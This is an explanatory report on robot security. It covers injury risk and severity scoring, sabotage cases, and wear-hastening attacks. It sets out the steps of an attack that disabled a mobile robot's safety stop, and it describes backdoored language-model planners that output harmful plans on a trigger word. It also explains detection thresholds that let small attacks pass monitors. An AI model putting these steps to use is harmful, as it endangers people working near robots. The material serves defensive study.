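A drone falls when its motors stop. If air resistance is ignored, a two-kilogram drone that falls 20 metres hits the ground at almost 20 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is then about 390 joules, more than that of a 300-kilogram warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second.

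A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Some of these machines weigh nearly 200 pounds, or about 90 kilograms, according to Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. If such a robot's centre of mass drops 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 620 joules. According to the article, the German company Neura Robotics is reportedly designing its humanoids to collapse on themselves if their joints break and they can't keep their balance. Folding straight down should endanger fewer people than toppling sideways, but it would still endanger someone kneeling at the robot's feet.

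An arm without brakes sinks under its own weight when it loses power, and some grippers drop what they are holding. Brakes keep the arm from sinking, but they can also keep a person trapped if the arm locks while pressing them against a table. Rescuers then need a way to release the brakes by hand.

In a controlled stop, which is gentler, the drone lands, the humanoid kneels or the arm puts down its load before the power goes off. This requires working sensors and software, which the attacker may control, so the stop may never happen. Engineers therefore have to choose between a controlled stop and an immediate power cut, which is hard to block but may make the machine fall.

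They can combine the two by allowing a fixed time for the controlled stop and then cutting the power regardless. This suits the warehouse robot, which needs one second to brake from 1.5 metres per second. It works much less well for a drone, which may need a minute to land, because an attacker could fly it into a crowd in that time.

### How severity scores count an injury

An operator with hundreds of known flaws has to decide which to repair first. Severity scores out of 10, such as the 9.8 for the flaw in Universal Robots' Dashboard Server, normally come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of scoring systems, describes version 3 as the most widely used. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, version 3 calculates:

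Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The first line measures how easy the attack is. *AV* depends on where the attacker must be, *AC* on how complex the attack is, *PR* on what access the attacker needs beforehand and *UI* on whether a user must do something. The second line measures the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). Each of these three is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none.

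This formula has no term for injury to people, so a flaw that lets an attacker read, change and block everything gets the same impact score in a printer as in a robot arm.

*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to correct this. RVSS adds 1.2 × *H* inside the square brackets, where *H* is 0.15 if the flaw could endanger the robot's surroundings and 0.35 if it could endanger people. It also gives older flaws a higher exploitability score, on the grounds that the maker should have fixed them by now, and distinguishes robots in public places from robots that few people can touch.

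One example is VGo, a wheeled robot with a video screen that lets someone elsewhere take part in a meeting. An attacker on a nearby network could make it run commands.

- **CVSS:** Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 2.84. All three losses are high, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The sum of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8.
- **RVSS:** The flaw was less than a year old, which multiplies exploitability by 1.1 and makes it 3.12. With *H* at 0.15, impact rises to 7.03. The sum is 10.15, so the score is 10.

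They scored three more flaws in both systems:

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| VGo: a nearby attacker can run commands | 8.8 | 10 |
| Robotis educational robots: anyone who can connect can move the joints | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Universal Robots arms: a network attacker can gain root access | 10 | 10 |
| ROS 2 messaging software: a program never quits | 0 | 5.9 |

The lower score for the small Robotis robots makes sense because an attacker would usually have to get into the building first. The result for VGo is less convincing. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues describe the robot as slow and unlikely to hurt anyone, yet it gets the same 10 as an industrial arm whose safety mechanisms an attacker could switch off. Setting *H* to 0.35 for VGo would bring the sum to 11.69, which the cap again reduces to 10. For flaws that already score high, RVSS scores therefore can't show whether the danger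 is to property or to human life.

The score of 5.9 for the ROS 2 bug assumes that an attacker could use a program that hangs to take control of a robot, which the paper does not demonstrate. The paper also gives the age factor for flaws between one and three years old as 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in different places, and only 1.2 reproduces the Robotis score. The team worked for Alias Robotics and IOActive and chose all four examples, so the comparison illustrates the method but does not test it.

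Version 4.0 of CVSS has since added safety to two groups of measures, according to FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, as quoted by SecurityWeek. One group is supplemental, which means it gives extra information. *Safety*, a page from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the values of the supplemental safety measure as "present" and "negligible". "Present" covers three consequence categories from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, from marginal to catastrophic, so a major injury and several deaths get the same label. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026), a paper on security compliance in critical infrastructure, points out that the supplemental value doesn't directly influence the base score, which is the number that makers usually publish.

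Operators use the other group, called environmental, to adjust the score to their own circumstances. If people could predictably get hurt, the operator can enter "safety" for the effect on systems beyond the vulnerable one. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* shows that this puts the effect in the highest of three levels, whatever the loss of data. Two warehouses may then rate the same flaw differently, which is reasonable if only one lets people walk among the robots. But an operator who never makes the adjustment is left with a score based on data.

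CISA offers a decision tree instead of a numerical score. In the version that *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reproduces, the effect on public well-being can be minimal, material or irreversible. An irreversible effect always makes the overall impact high, even if the machine hardly matters to its owner's business. This distinguishes losing a hand from losing access to a file better than adding a point or two to a score would.

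However, a financial loss can rank as high as physical harm. The top level in CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* includes both multiple deaths and the collapse of a financial system that the software supports.

### Damage to industrial machines

The best-known sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It was built to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. It changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal operation. Outside analysts estimate that about 1,000 centrifuges broke. Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of computers, but most suffered no physical damage because it acted only on controllers with a particular configuration. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

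In 2014, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency reported an attack on a steel mill. The attackers used deceptive emails to get into the office network and moved from there to the production network. Control components failed, and the plant suffered massive damage because staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly. The agency did not name the company or the attackers, and it isn't clear whether the attackers meant to wreck the furnace.

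In the Aurora experiment in 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States set out to destroy a large diesel generator by computer. A generator has to turn in step with the electricity grid it feeds. Through a relay that normally protected the equipment, the engineers repeatedly disconnected the generator, let it fall out of step and reconnected it. Each time, the grid wrenched the heavy rotor back into step. The generator shook, smoked and broke down within minutes.

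These cases leave little doubt that software can break heavy machinery. But they involved fixed plants, and Stuxnet's attackers had extensive resources and detailed knowledge of the target, so the cases are weak evidence of how often criminals will attack a mobile robot.

### What researchers have made robots do

The robot demonstration closest to Aurora concerns Mobile Industrial Robots' MiR-100. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, describe how its safety scanners reported to a safety controller, a small dedicated computer that cut the motor power when an obstacle came too close. The attack took four steps:

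1. The attacker joined the robot's own Wi-Fi network with its default password.
2. From there, the attacker could reach the safety controller, whose default password nobody had changed during integration.
3. The attacker downloaded the safety program and altered it to ignore the scanners.
4. After the attacker uploaded the altered program, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them.

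The same method could disable the emergency stop. The maker has since fixed the flaw. The warehouse robot's wired stop resists such an attack only if its wires run straight to the motor drives. If they pass through a controller that can be reprogrammed over the network, anyone who gets past the controller's password could disable the stop.

A more widely reported demonstration, *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), appeared at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. It shows how an attacker can hide a backdoor in a language model that plans a robot's tasks. Many robots send their requests to a general model on a central server, and the attacker can't alter that model. To adapt it to a particular job, the developer trains a soft prompt, a small set of numbers placed in front of each request. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies training data for it. In most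 of the experiments, a tenth of the training examples paired a nonsense word such as "herical" with a harmful plan.

The team tested seven language models with two trigger words each. The models produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time when a trigger was present, and behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time without one. When one model had 20 triggers, even the least effective trigger worked 98.1% of the time.

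The team's physical demonstration used a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table. When asked to "serve apple herical", the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and moved to attack the hand. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, wrongly calls the machine a humanoid. He also writes that the attack was nearly 100% successful across "robot models", but that figure is for plans written by language models. The paper gives no success rate for the real robot, and the team's website, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, shows that robot in one malicious run.

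A harmful plan won't necessarily injure anyone. In a household simulator, ordinary plans from the attacked models achieved their goals in only 45% to 71% of cases on average. Al Nahian and colleagues don't report how often a harmful plan would succeed there. An attacker also has to get the trigger into a request while someone's hand is within the robot's reach. The paper's claim that its demonstration shows the threat "can be fatal" is therefore too strong, but the danger is real. An arm's force limits may make a bump harmless, but a sharp knife can cut with very little force.

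The same technique can stop a robot from working. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) added a few poisoned examples to the training data of a small vision-language-action model. When a trigger word came before an instruction, a real pick-and-place arm moved to a fixed position instead of doing its task. In a warehouse, this would mostly waste working time, but the arm could hit someone in its way.

None of these accounts mentions an injured person, and in the GEEKCon demonstration the hijacked humanoid punched a mannequin. Surve and colleagues noted a lack of documented attacks on humanoids, but that doesn't rule out attacks on drones or factory arms, and accident investigators may miss an intrusion if they aren't looking for one. It is therefore uncertain whether a hacked robot has ever injured anyone, though there is much stronger evidence that such injuries are possible than that any have occurred.

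### Are spying, ransom and downtime likelier?

Most criminals want money, and injuring a worker attracts the police without earning them any. Locking a warehouse's robots until the owner pays is a more obvious way to profit, and Akerbeltz, the demonstration ransomware for the UR3 arm, shows that it could work. A competitor or a state may prefer a robot that keeps working normally while it films the building.

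The evidence for spying is also mixed. ZME Science's *Cybersecurity Experts Say These Humanoid Robots Secretly Send Data to China* reports that Unitree's G1 streams its microphone and camera feeds to servers in China, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. The flaws in the Shark and DJI vacuums are stronger evidence that outsiders can watch through robots' cameras, but they don't show that criminals have done so.

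Even so, data and money are probably the more likely losses, which can justify spending on protection against ransom attacks first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warehouse has a 2% chance each year of a ransom attack costing 500,000 dollars, and a 0.01% chance of an attack that kills someone. The expected cost of ransom is 10,000 dollars a year. If a death counts as a loss of 13 million dollars, roughly the value US agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the expected cost of deaths is 1,300 dollars a year.

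The calculation adds up losses that fall on different people. The company can insure itself against most of the ransom, but the packer bears the risk of dying and gets none of the money the company saves by ignoring that risk. The figure for deaths is also far less certain than the figure for ransoms, because insurers have data on many ransom cases and hardly any robot attacks.

An operator cannot always protect against one kind of loss and accept the other, because an attack meant only to extort money can also cause physical damage. Ransomware that locks a robot's files while it is driving may crash the navigation software. Unless the motor drives stop when no new command arrives within a set time, a 300-kilogram robot could then continue down an aisle with nothing steering it.

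## How do wear and drift change a robot, and can an attacker hasten them?

Ordinary use also damages a robot, but more slowly than a collision does. Wear is the physical deterioration of parts through use. Drift is a gradual change in the robot's measurements or performance from any cause, including wear, heat and dirt. Either can make the settings stored at commissioning wrong, even if nobody changes them. An attacker who can influence how hard the robot works may be able to make this happen sooner.

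### What ages in the warehouse robot

| Part | What happens to it | What changes in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gears | teeth wear and leave play between them | the hand stops in slightly different places |
| Bearings | surfaces pit and crack | friction and vibration, and eventually a seized joint or wheel |
| Belts | stretch, and may skip a tooth | movement lags, or a joint's zero position shifts |
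| Tyres | lose thickness and grip | wrong distance estimates and longer braking |
| Cables | strands break where they bend | signals drop out, at first only in some positions |
| Batteries | hold less charge, and their resistance rises | shorter shifts and a lower voltage under load |
| Motors | heat weakens magnets and insulation | less force, or a short circuit |
| Lenses | collect scratches and dust | shorter range and missed objects |
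| Sensor zero points | shift with age and temperature | a stationary robot appears to turn or lean |

Some of these changes are easy to underestimate. If the shoulder gears have 0.1 degrees of play, the hand of an arm extended to 80 centimetres can move by about 1.4 millimetres. Resetting the joint's zero position can't correct this, because the error reverses when the force on the joint reverses. If a tyre wears from a radius of 10 centimetres to 9.5, the robot calculates that it has driven 20 metres when it has driven 19. The laser scanner may not correct this error in a long, uniform aisle.

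For *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy*, engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved a UR5 robot arm through a grid of points and compared the tool's actual positions with the intended ones. They also recorded data such as current, torque and temperature in each joint 125 times a second, to help trace errors to their causes. *Pose Compensation Method for Robotic Manipulators Based on Transformer* reports that in these tests the arm warmed from about 25 °C to 35 °C over two hours. It carried either 0.7 or 2 kilograms and moved at half or full speed.

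These conditions reveal more about drift than about years of wear, despite the word "degradation" in the title. For example, an aluminium arm 80 centimetres long grows by about 0.2 millimetres when it warms by 10 degrees, and shrinks again when it cools. NIST gives no single figure for the accuracy lost, and one would mean little without the load, speed and temperature at which it was measured.

A factory can use the same kind of comparison to track wear. NIST (2019) describes a check in which the robot makes a series of programmed moves and an instrument measures how far each position is from the target. It takes as little as ten minutes. If the factory repeated it every month with the same load and a warm arm, a lasting change would suggest wear or damage. *Industrial Robot Accuracy Degradation Monitoring and Quick Health Assessment* (Qiao and Weiss, 2019) adds a way to separate the robot's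 own errors from the instrument's uncertainty. The fault may also be outside the arm, such as in a worn turntable. *Examining Workcell Kinematic Chains* (Klinger and Weiss) describes a method, still under development, for finding which part of an installation contributes to the error.

### How load shortens a bearing's life

Even a clean, well-greased bearing eventually fails, because the balls press on the same metal surfaces again and again until they crack. NSK's *Dynamic Load Ratings and Fatigue Life* gives this formula for ball bearings:

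*L*₁₀ = (*C*/*P*)³

*L*₁₀ is the life in millions of revolutions, *C* is the bearing's rated capacity and *P* is the load on it. ISO 281 (ISO, 2007) defines *L*₁₀ as the life associated with 90% reliability, so about one bearing in ten fails sooner.

Suppose one of the robot's wheel bearings has a capacity of 10,000 newtons and carries 1,000. The formula gives a life of 1,000 million revolutions. At 1.5 metres per second the wheel turns about 2.4 times a second, so the bearing would last about 13 years of non-stop driving. Raising the load by 20% cuts that life to 1/1.2³, or 58%, which is less than eight years, and doubling the load cuts it to an eighth.

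These estimates cover only metal fatigue. The ISO standard excludes wear, corrosion and electrical erosion, though a modified version of the calculation allows for poor lubrication and dirt. A bearing in a dusty warehouse may therefore fail long before the simple formula predicts.

### Ageing a robot that still does its job

An attacker who wants to hasten a robot's wear has to let it keep working. De Sá and colleagues, who simulated the attack on a motor's speed described earlier, use the term service degradation for attacks that reduce a machine's efficiency or the average time between its failures without stopping it at once. If the attacker misjudges the machine, it may stop immediately and reveal the attack. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (2024), a conceptual study, considers attacks that range from blocking a task to damaging the robot's whole structure.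 In one of its examples, a robot can still drive around but can't use its arm, so its owner would soon notice. Hastened wear would be harder to notice because the robot would keep delivering boxes.

An attacker could hasten wear by making the robot accelerate harder, but this affects some parts less than the bearing formula suggests. Lifting a five-kilogram box with an upward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared takes 59 newtons, most of which only holds the box up. To raise the force by 20%, an attacker would have to more than double the acceleration, and the extra force would last only while the box was speeding up. In a joint that swings the arm sideways, gravity doesn't contribute to the load, so doubling the acceleration roughly doubles the torque on the gears.

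Even short overloads shorten a bearing's life. Doubling the load makes each revolution do eight times the damage. If a bearing carries double the load for a tenth of its revolutions, and damage simply adds up, it ages 0.9 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 times as fast. It then lasts 59% as long as it otherwise would, about the same as under a constant 20% overload.

Vibration could be more effective. In the simplified controller from the section on control loops, a gain of 1.8 made a joint overshoot repeatedly before settling. To correct an error of 1 degree, that joint moves 1.8 degrees, then 1.44 back, and so on, for a total of 9 degrees. A gain of 0.5 would correct the same error with 1 degree of movement. At 100 steps a second, the shaking fades to almost nothing within a fifth of a second, so the arm would still place its box correctly. Friction and mass would change these figures in a real joint, but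 the extra reversals would still wear the gears and bearings.

Heat ages motors, batteries and electronics. A common rule of thumb is that motor insulation lasts half as long for every 10 °C rise in temperature. An attacker with root access might be able to switch off a cooling fan or remove the pauses between heavy lifts. Someone with only an account on the fleet service could send each robot to distant shelves when nearer ones hold the same goods. Doubling the distance driven would halve the time until the wheel bearings wore out, and the battery would need charging more often.

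Ahamed and Roy (2025), in *Generating Sustainability-Targeting Attacks For Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied how an attacker could choose such changes systematically. The attacker tries to maximise *S* − *E*, where *S* is the machine's long-term losses, such as wasted energy, and *E* is the effort the attack takes. The attack must also stay stealthy. They derived conditions for the best attack and illustrated the attack in a simulation. Their method could apply to wear if *S* measured it, but it assumes that the attacker knows the whole system and can alter every command to its motors. They didn't test it on a robot.

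### Batteries and processors

The nearest evidence from real machines concerns electric scooters. *E-Trojans* (Casagrande, Cestaro and colleagues, 2024) studied two Xiaomi models whose battery controllers accepted new software without checking a signature. An attacker could install altered software through a malicious phone app or from within Bluetooth range. The altered software turned off the protection against over-draining, which permanently damages battery cells. In three hours, the attack halved the running time of one scooter's battery.

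Casagrande and colleagues designed this attack as ransomware, so the owner would receive a ransom demand and know something was wrong. A slower version could look like an ageing battery. Xiaomi rated the problem's severity as medium (5.8 out of 10) and closed the report as "informative", which the researchers disputed. Many robots also use lithium-ion batteries with programmable controllers, but the result applies only to robots whose controllers accept unsigned software and let it override the battery's protection.

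Wearing out a battery by overcharging it takes longer. Sripad, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2017), in *Vulnerabilities of Electric Vehicle Battery Packs to Cyberattacks*, simulated an attacker who kept charging a car's battery for an hour after it was full. With each cell 0.4 volts above its normal limit, a new battery fell in about 200 days to 80% of its original capacity, the usual end of its life in a car. Older batteries suffered more than new ones from overcharging but less from an attack that ran extra equipment, such as the air conditioning. They used an experimentally validated battery model but didn't wear out a real battery this way.

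An attacker might also target a robot through its charger. In one experiment, researchers manipulated the power supply of wireless chargers and caused overheating and overcharging. Surve and colleagues cite this experiment and suggest that humanoids with external power adapters could face a similar attack, but they are extrapolating from another kind of device.

Software can in principle wear out part of a processor too. Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores*, describe how this could happen:

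1. A transistor slows down with use, and how fast it does so depends partly on the data it processes.
2. The attacker runs a program, without root access, that feeds a chosen circuit the data that ages it fastest.
3. The circuit becomes too slow to finish a calculation before the processor's next clock tick.
4. The processor keeps an old value instead of the new one, so another program that uses the same circuit gets a wrong result.

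In simulations of one processor's arithmetic unit, the attack shortened the life of the chosen circuit by a factor of up to 7.1. At that rate, a circuit that would normally last ten years would fail after about 17 months. The attacker must know the processor's design in detail and have a program that can run for long periods without anyone removing it. Someone with that much access to the warehouse robot could alter its navigation software the same day, so the attack makes more sense for someone who wants the failure to look like a defective chip.

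### The propeller that broke on the fourth climb

*dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known physical demonstration of a delayed failure. In its scenario, a hobbyist made replacement drone propellers on a 3D printer. The attackers used a deceptive email to take control of his computer, then replaced the propeller's design file with an altered version. The printer then produced a weakened propeller, although no one had tampered with the printer or the drone.

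The attackers needed to weaken the propeller but have it survive installation and the start of a flight. They chose the joint between the blades and the central cap, where the forces are greatest. Drilling holes there had little effect, and large gaps inside the joint made the propeller break within seconds. After several attempts, they settled on very small internal gaps with some added support. The altered propeller looked normal from the outside.

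The drone flew for more than five minutes with four unaltered propellers. The team then fitted one altered propeller. The propeller survived three rapid climbs and broke during the fourth, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the flight. The drone fell and shattered, destroying a motor and the camera.

This shows that a change to a file can make a part fail after it has passed a visual check and worked normally. However, the delay was under two minutes, and Belikovetsky and colleagues report one such flight. They also weakened the part before anyone used it, rather than making a sound part wear faster. A longer test at full speed before the first flight would probably have revealed the flaw in this propeller, but not in one that took weeks to fail.

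Direct evidence for wear attacks on robots is very thin:

| Study | What deteriorated or failed | How quickly | Real hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belikovetsky and colleagues | a drone propeller weakened during printing | 1 minute 43 seconds | yes, one flight |
| Casagrande and colleagues | a scooter battery | 3 hours | yes |
| Sripad and colleagues | a car battery | about 200 days | no |
| Mashburn and colleagues | one circuit in a processor | up to 7.1 times faster than normal | no |
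| de Sá and colleagues | nothing measured, but a motor overshot its speed | – | no |

None of these studies wore out a robot's gears or bearings through altered commands, and Stuxnet targeted centrifuges. Such an attack on a robot is physically plausible and would be hard to prove. It would also be slow, so if the attacker loses access after a week, the next service may repair any damage.

### Learned controllers on an ageing body

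Wear is a particular problem for robots controlled by a neural network. During training, the network learns how a particular body moves in response to commands. If a worn knee later delivers 70% of the expected force, the leg misses its target position. The next command then starts from a position that was rare or absent in training, so errors can build up until the robot falls. The integral term of a PID controller can partly make up for the lost force, but a neural network does this only if it has learned to compensate.

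In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and Zuo proposed a robot controller that can adapt to weakened joints. They gave each joint a health value *h* between 0 and 1 and multiplied the controller's command by it. A joint with *h* = 0.7 carries out 70% of its command, and one with *h* = 0 does nothing. A separate network estimates each joint's health by comparing the last ten commands with the movements that followed. The controller receives these estimates and can shift work to the stronger joints.

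The team tested this on a simple simulated walking figure called Walker (with up to three weakened joints), the Unitree Go2 (up to eight), the two-legged robot Cassie (up to eight) and a Panda arm (up to four). The table gives some of the results with weakened joints. The walking results are scores that can't be compared between robots, and the Panda results are success rates.

| Task | Normal training | Trained with weakened joints | Trained with weakened joints and given health estimates |
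|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Panda, opening a cabinet drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Training with weakened joints helped only modestly in most tasks and slightly reduced the success rate in stacking. Information about which joints were weak helped much more. The paper's largest gain, 928%, was for Cassie with six to eight weakened joints, mainly because the normal controller scored only 3.94 there. Even with the health estimates, the Panda arm failed to stack the cubes in almost three out of four attempts.

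Zhang and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation and leave tests on real robots to future work. The mildest weakening they tested was 30%, so the study doesn't cover early wear, when a joint has lost perhaps 5% of its force. Scaling down the command also leaves out play in the gears, extra friction and delays. For the Go2 and Cassie, it shortens the commanded movement, whereas a real worn joint with its own feedback controller would still be driven toward the full target.

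Otomo and colleagues used a very similar multiplication to represent an attacker, so the health estimates might also help against some attacks. But a controller that compensates well hides the problem, and operators can't tell from the estimate whether age or an intruder weakened the joint.

### Safety margins that shrink

Engineers set many safety distances at commissioning, when the robot is new. In the earlier example, the loaded warehouse robot needed 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. Suppose the integrator set the scanner's protective field to 1.3 metres, which left a margin of 25 centimetres. As the tyres and brakes wear, the margin shrinks:

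| Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (new) | 1.05 m | 25 cm |
| 1.2 | 1.24 m | 6 cm |
| 1.0 | 1.43 m | none, 13 cm too far |
| 0.8 | 1.71 m | none, 41 cm too far |

A 20% loss of braking uses up three quarters of the margin. The scanner and its wired stop still work as they did when new, so a test that checks only whether the robot stops, without measuring how far it travels before stopping, would miss the problem. These figures are hypothetical, and how quickly a real robot's braking weakens depends on its tyres, floor, load and maintenance.

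Software safety checks can become outdated in the same way. *BALLAST* (2026) simulates an industrial pumping system with a safety check that predicts the effect of each command. To imitate wear, the study changed the pump efficiency in the check's internal model so that it no longer matched the simulated system. A 10% mismatch raised the squared error in following the target by 85%, or the typical error by 36%, with only one safety violation in 50 runs. A robot braking in front of a person has much less time to correct a wrong prediction than this pumping system does.

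Wear can also make other attacks easier. If an attacker makes the scanner wait for two more 30-millisecond sweeps, the warehouse robot travels another 9 centimetres before it starts to brake. The new robot would still stop with 16 centimetres to spare, but the one that had lost a fifth of its braking would overshoot by 3 centimetres.

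## Can a monitor tell an attack from ordinary wear?

A warehouse robot that stops too late may have worn brakes, or someone may have changed its settings. The operator needs to find out which, because worn brakes need repair, while tampering means the intruder's access must be cut off. Monitoring software can often detect that something is wrong, but finding the cause is much harder.

### Two kinds of alarm

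Many monitors start from a residual, the difference between what a model of the robot predicts and what the robot measures:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

Here *y* is the measurement and *ŷ* is the prediction. If the commands should have turned the arm's elbow to 30 degrees and its sensor reads 30.4, the residual is 0.4 degrees. Sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so the residual is rarely zero, and the monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm.

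The simplest rule sets a limit on each residual. Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a common version that first scales the residual by its usual size. For one sensor, it is:

*g* = *r*²/*s*², with an alarm if *g* > *η*

*s* is the typical size of the residual in normal operation (its standard deviation), and *η* is the threshold. Suppose a monitor makes 20 independent checks a second and the normal residuals follow a bell curve. If it allows residuals up to three times *s*, it raises a false alarm about every 19 seconds. At five times *s*, it raises about one a day, but an attacker can cause an error two thirds larger without triggering an alarm.

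A running sum, known as a cumulative sum or CUSUM, can detect small errors that persist:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + |*r*ₜ| − *b*), with an alarm if *S*ₜ > *h*

*b* is an allowance for ordinary noise, and *h* is the alarm limit. Suppose the warehouse robot passes a marker every 20 metres and compares that distance with the one calculated from its wheels. If the calculated distance is 1% too long, the residual is 20 centimetres each time. A 30-centimetre limit on single residuals would never trigger an alarm. Ignoring noise, with *b* at 10 centimetres and *h* at 50, the running sum grows by 10 centimetres per marker and raises an alarm at the sixth, after 120 metres. But an error of 0.5% would add nothing to the sum, so this monitor would never detect it.

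### One error, two causes

A worn tyre can cause the same 1% error. If wear has reduced a wheel's radius from 10 centimetres to 9.9, the robot has driven only 99 metres when its software calculates 100.

Now suppose the tyre is new and someone has changed the stored radius to 10.1 centimetres. The software again calculates 100 metres when the robot has driven 99. Odometry, the distance calculated from the wheels' rotation, can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a better statistical test applied to the same numbers. The operator needs other evidence:

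| Evidence | Worn tyre | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Odometry | 100 m | 100 m |
| Landmarks at known positions | 99 m | 99 m |
| Measured wheel radius | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| Stored wheel radius | 10 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Signed settings log | no change recorded | a recorded change, or a stored value that doesn't match the log |

A landmark reveals the error but not its cause. Measuring the wheel distinguishes wear from an attack, but a calliper may mislead if the wheel is unloaded, because a soft tyre flattens under load. Rolling the loaded robot forward for ten turns of the wheel is a better test. The robot covers 6.28 metres if the wheel has its full radius and 6.22 metres if it is worn, a difference that can be measured with a tape.

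In a signed settings log, each entry contains the new value, the time and the signature of the person who made the change. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. If the operator keeps a copy on another computer, an intruder who edits the robot's settings file directly leaves a value that doesn't match the log. An intruder who has stolen a technician's key can create an entry that looks legitimate, so the operator should also ask the technician whether they made the change.

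Someone with root access could make the software calculate with a wheel size of 10.1 centimetres while displaying 10. The measured distance would then be 1% wrong, even though the tyre was the right size and neither the settings nor the log showed a change. The error wouldn't prove an attack, since the wheels may have slipped or somebody may have moved a marker, but it would be a good reason to inspect the software from another computer.

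### Finding the affected part

RIDS (robot intrusion detection system) was an early system for detecting attacks on both sensors and motors. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, tested it on a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. The robot could work out its position from its wheel sensors, a LiDAR or a motion-tracking system in the room.

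With three sensors, a majority vote fails if an attacker makes two of them agree on a false position. RIDS instead tests several hypotheses in parallel, each of which assumes that a different sensor is accurate. For each hypothesis, it takes four steps:

1. Predict where the commands should have taken the robot.
2. Compare the prediction with the sensor assumed to be accurate. A difference suggests that the motors did not carry out the commands.
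3. Correct the prediction for this difference and estimate the robot's position.
4. Compare the estimate with the other sensors. A difference suggests that their readings are false.

RIDS then picks the hypothesis that best fits the robot's physics. It can therefore work when two of three sensors give false readings, as long as the third is accurate.

Guo and colleagues tested RIDS in 11 runs with attacks and 9 without. The false positive rate averaged 0.86% and the false negative rate 0.97%. RIDS detected sensor attacks after 0.35 seconds on average and motor attacks after 0.61 seconds, although the abstract gives an average delay within 0.40 seconds. RIDS could also estimate the size of an attack. When the attackers shifted the robot's reported position by 7 centimetres, it estimated the shift at 6.9 centimetres.

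These are good results for an easy test. The robot drove at about 5 centimetres per second in an area of three by four metres, and the team chose the alarm settings using the same 20 runs, so the error rates would probably be higher on new data. The warehouse robot would travel 92 centimetres in 0.61 seconds at full speed, though a faster robot would normally run its checks more often.

RIDS also missed attacks that put the reported position off by less than about 2 centimetres or changed the speed by less than about 0.006 metres per second. The team considered such attacks unimportant because the robot's controller keeps the errors from adding up. But an error of 2 centimetres matters to an arm that passes a shelf with 2 centimetres to spare, even if it rarely matters in an aisle. The speed threshold was about 13% of this robot's speed, so a 1% change would have been far too small to raise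 an alarm.

RIDS can identify the affected part but, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, it does not distinguish a fault from an attack. They jammed a wheel in one attack and cut the LiDAR's wire in another, but a seized bearing or a cable that broke from bending could produce the same data. RIDS does ignore some brief disturbances, such as a bump in the floor, by waiting for two positive checks in a row for a sensor and three out of six for the motors. The wait doesn't help with a worn part, which causes an error at every check.

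### A camera the robot doesn't control

RIDS relies on the security of the computer it runs on, so an intruder with root access to that computer could falsify everything it compares. *ViSTR-GP* checks reported joint angles with an overhead camera that the robot controller cannot access. For each video frame, the software separates the arm from the background and estimates the joint angles from the arm's outline.

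The team tested this on one of five Yaskawa arms that assembled a model rocket in a laboratory. After recording ten normal cycles, they altered the arm's program so that the gripper ended up 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres too low. They ran each version three times and replayed joint data from a normal cycle to the monitor.

The camera's estimates were wrong by 2.8 degrees on average. At the shoulder of an 80-centimetre arm, such an error would shift the hand's estimated position by almost 4 centimetres, about 20 times the smallest deviation the team tested. The method can still work because the arm repeats the same movement, and the camera makes roughly the same error each time the arm reaches a given point in the cycle. The monitor can therefore subtract the average error at that point and test what remains.

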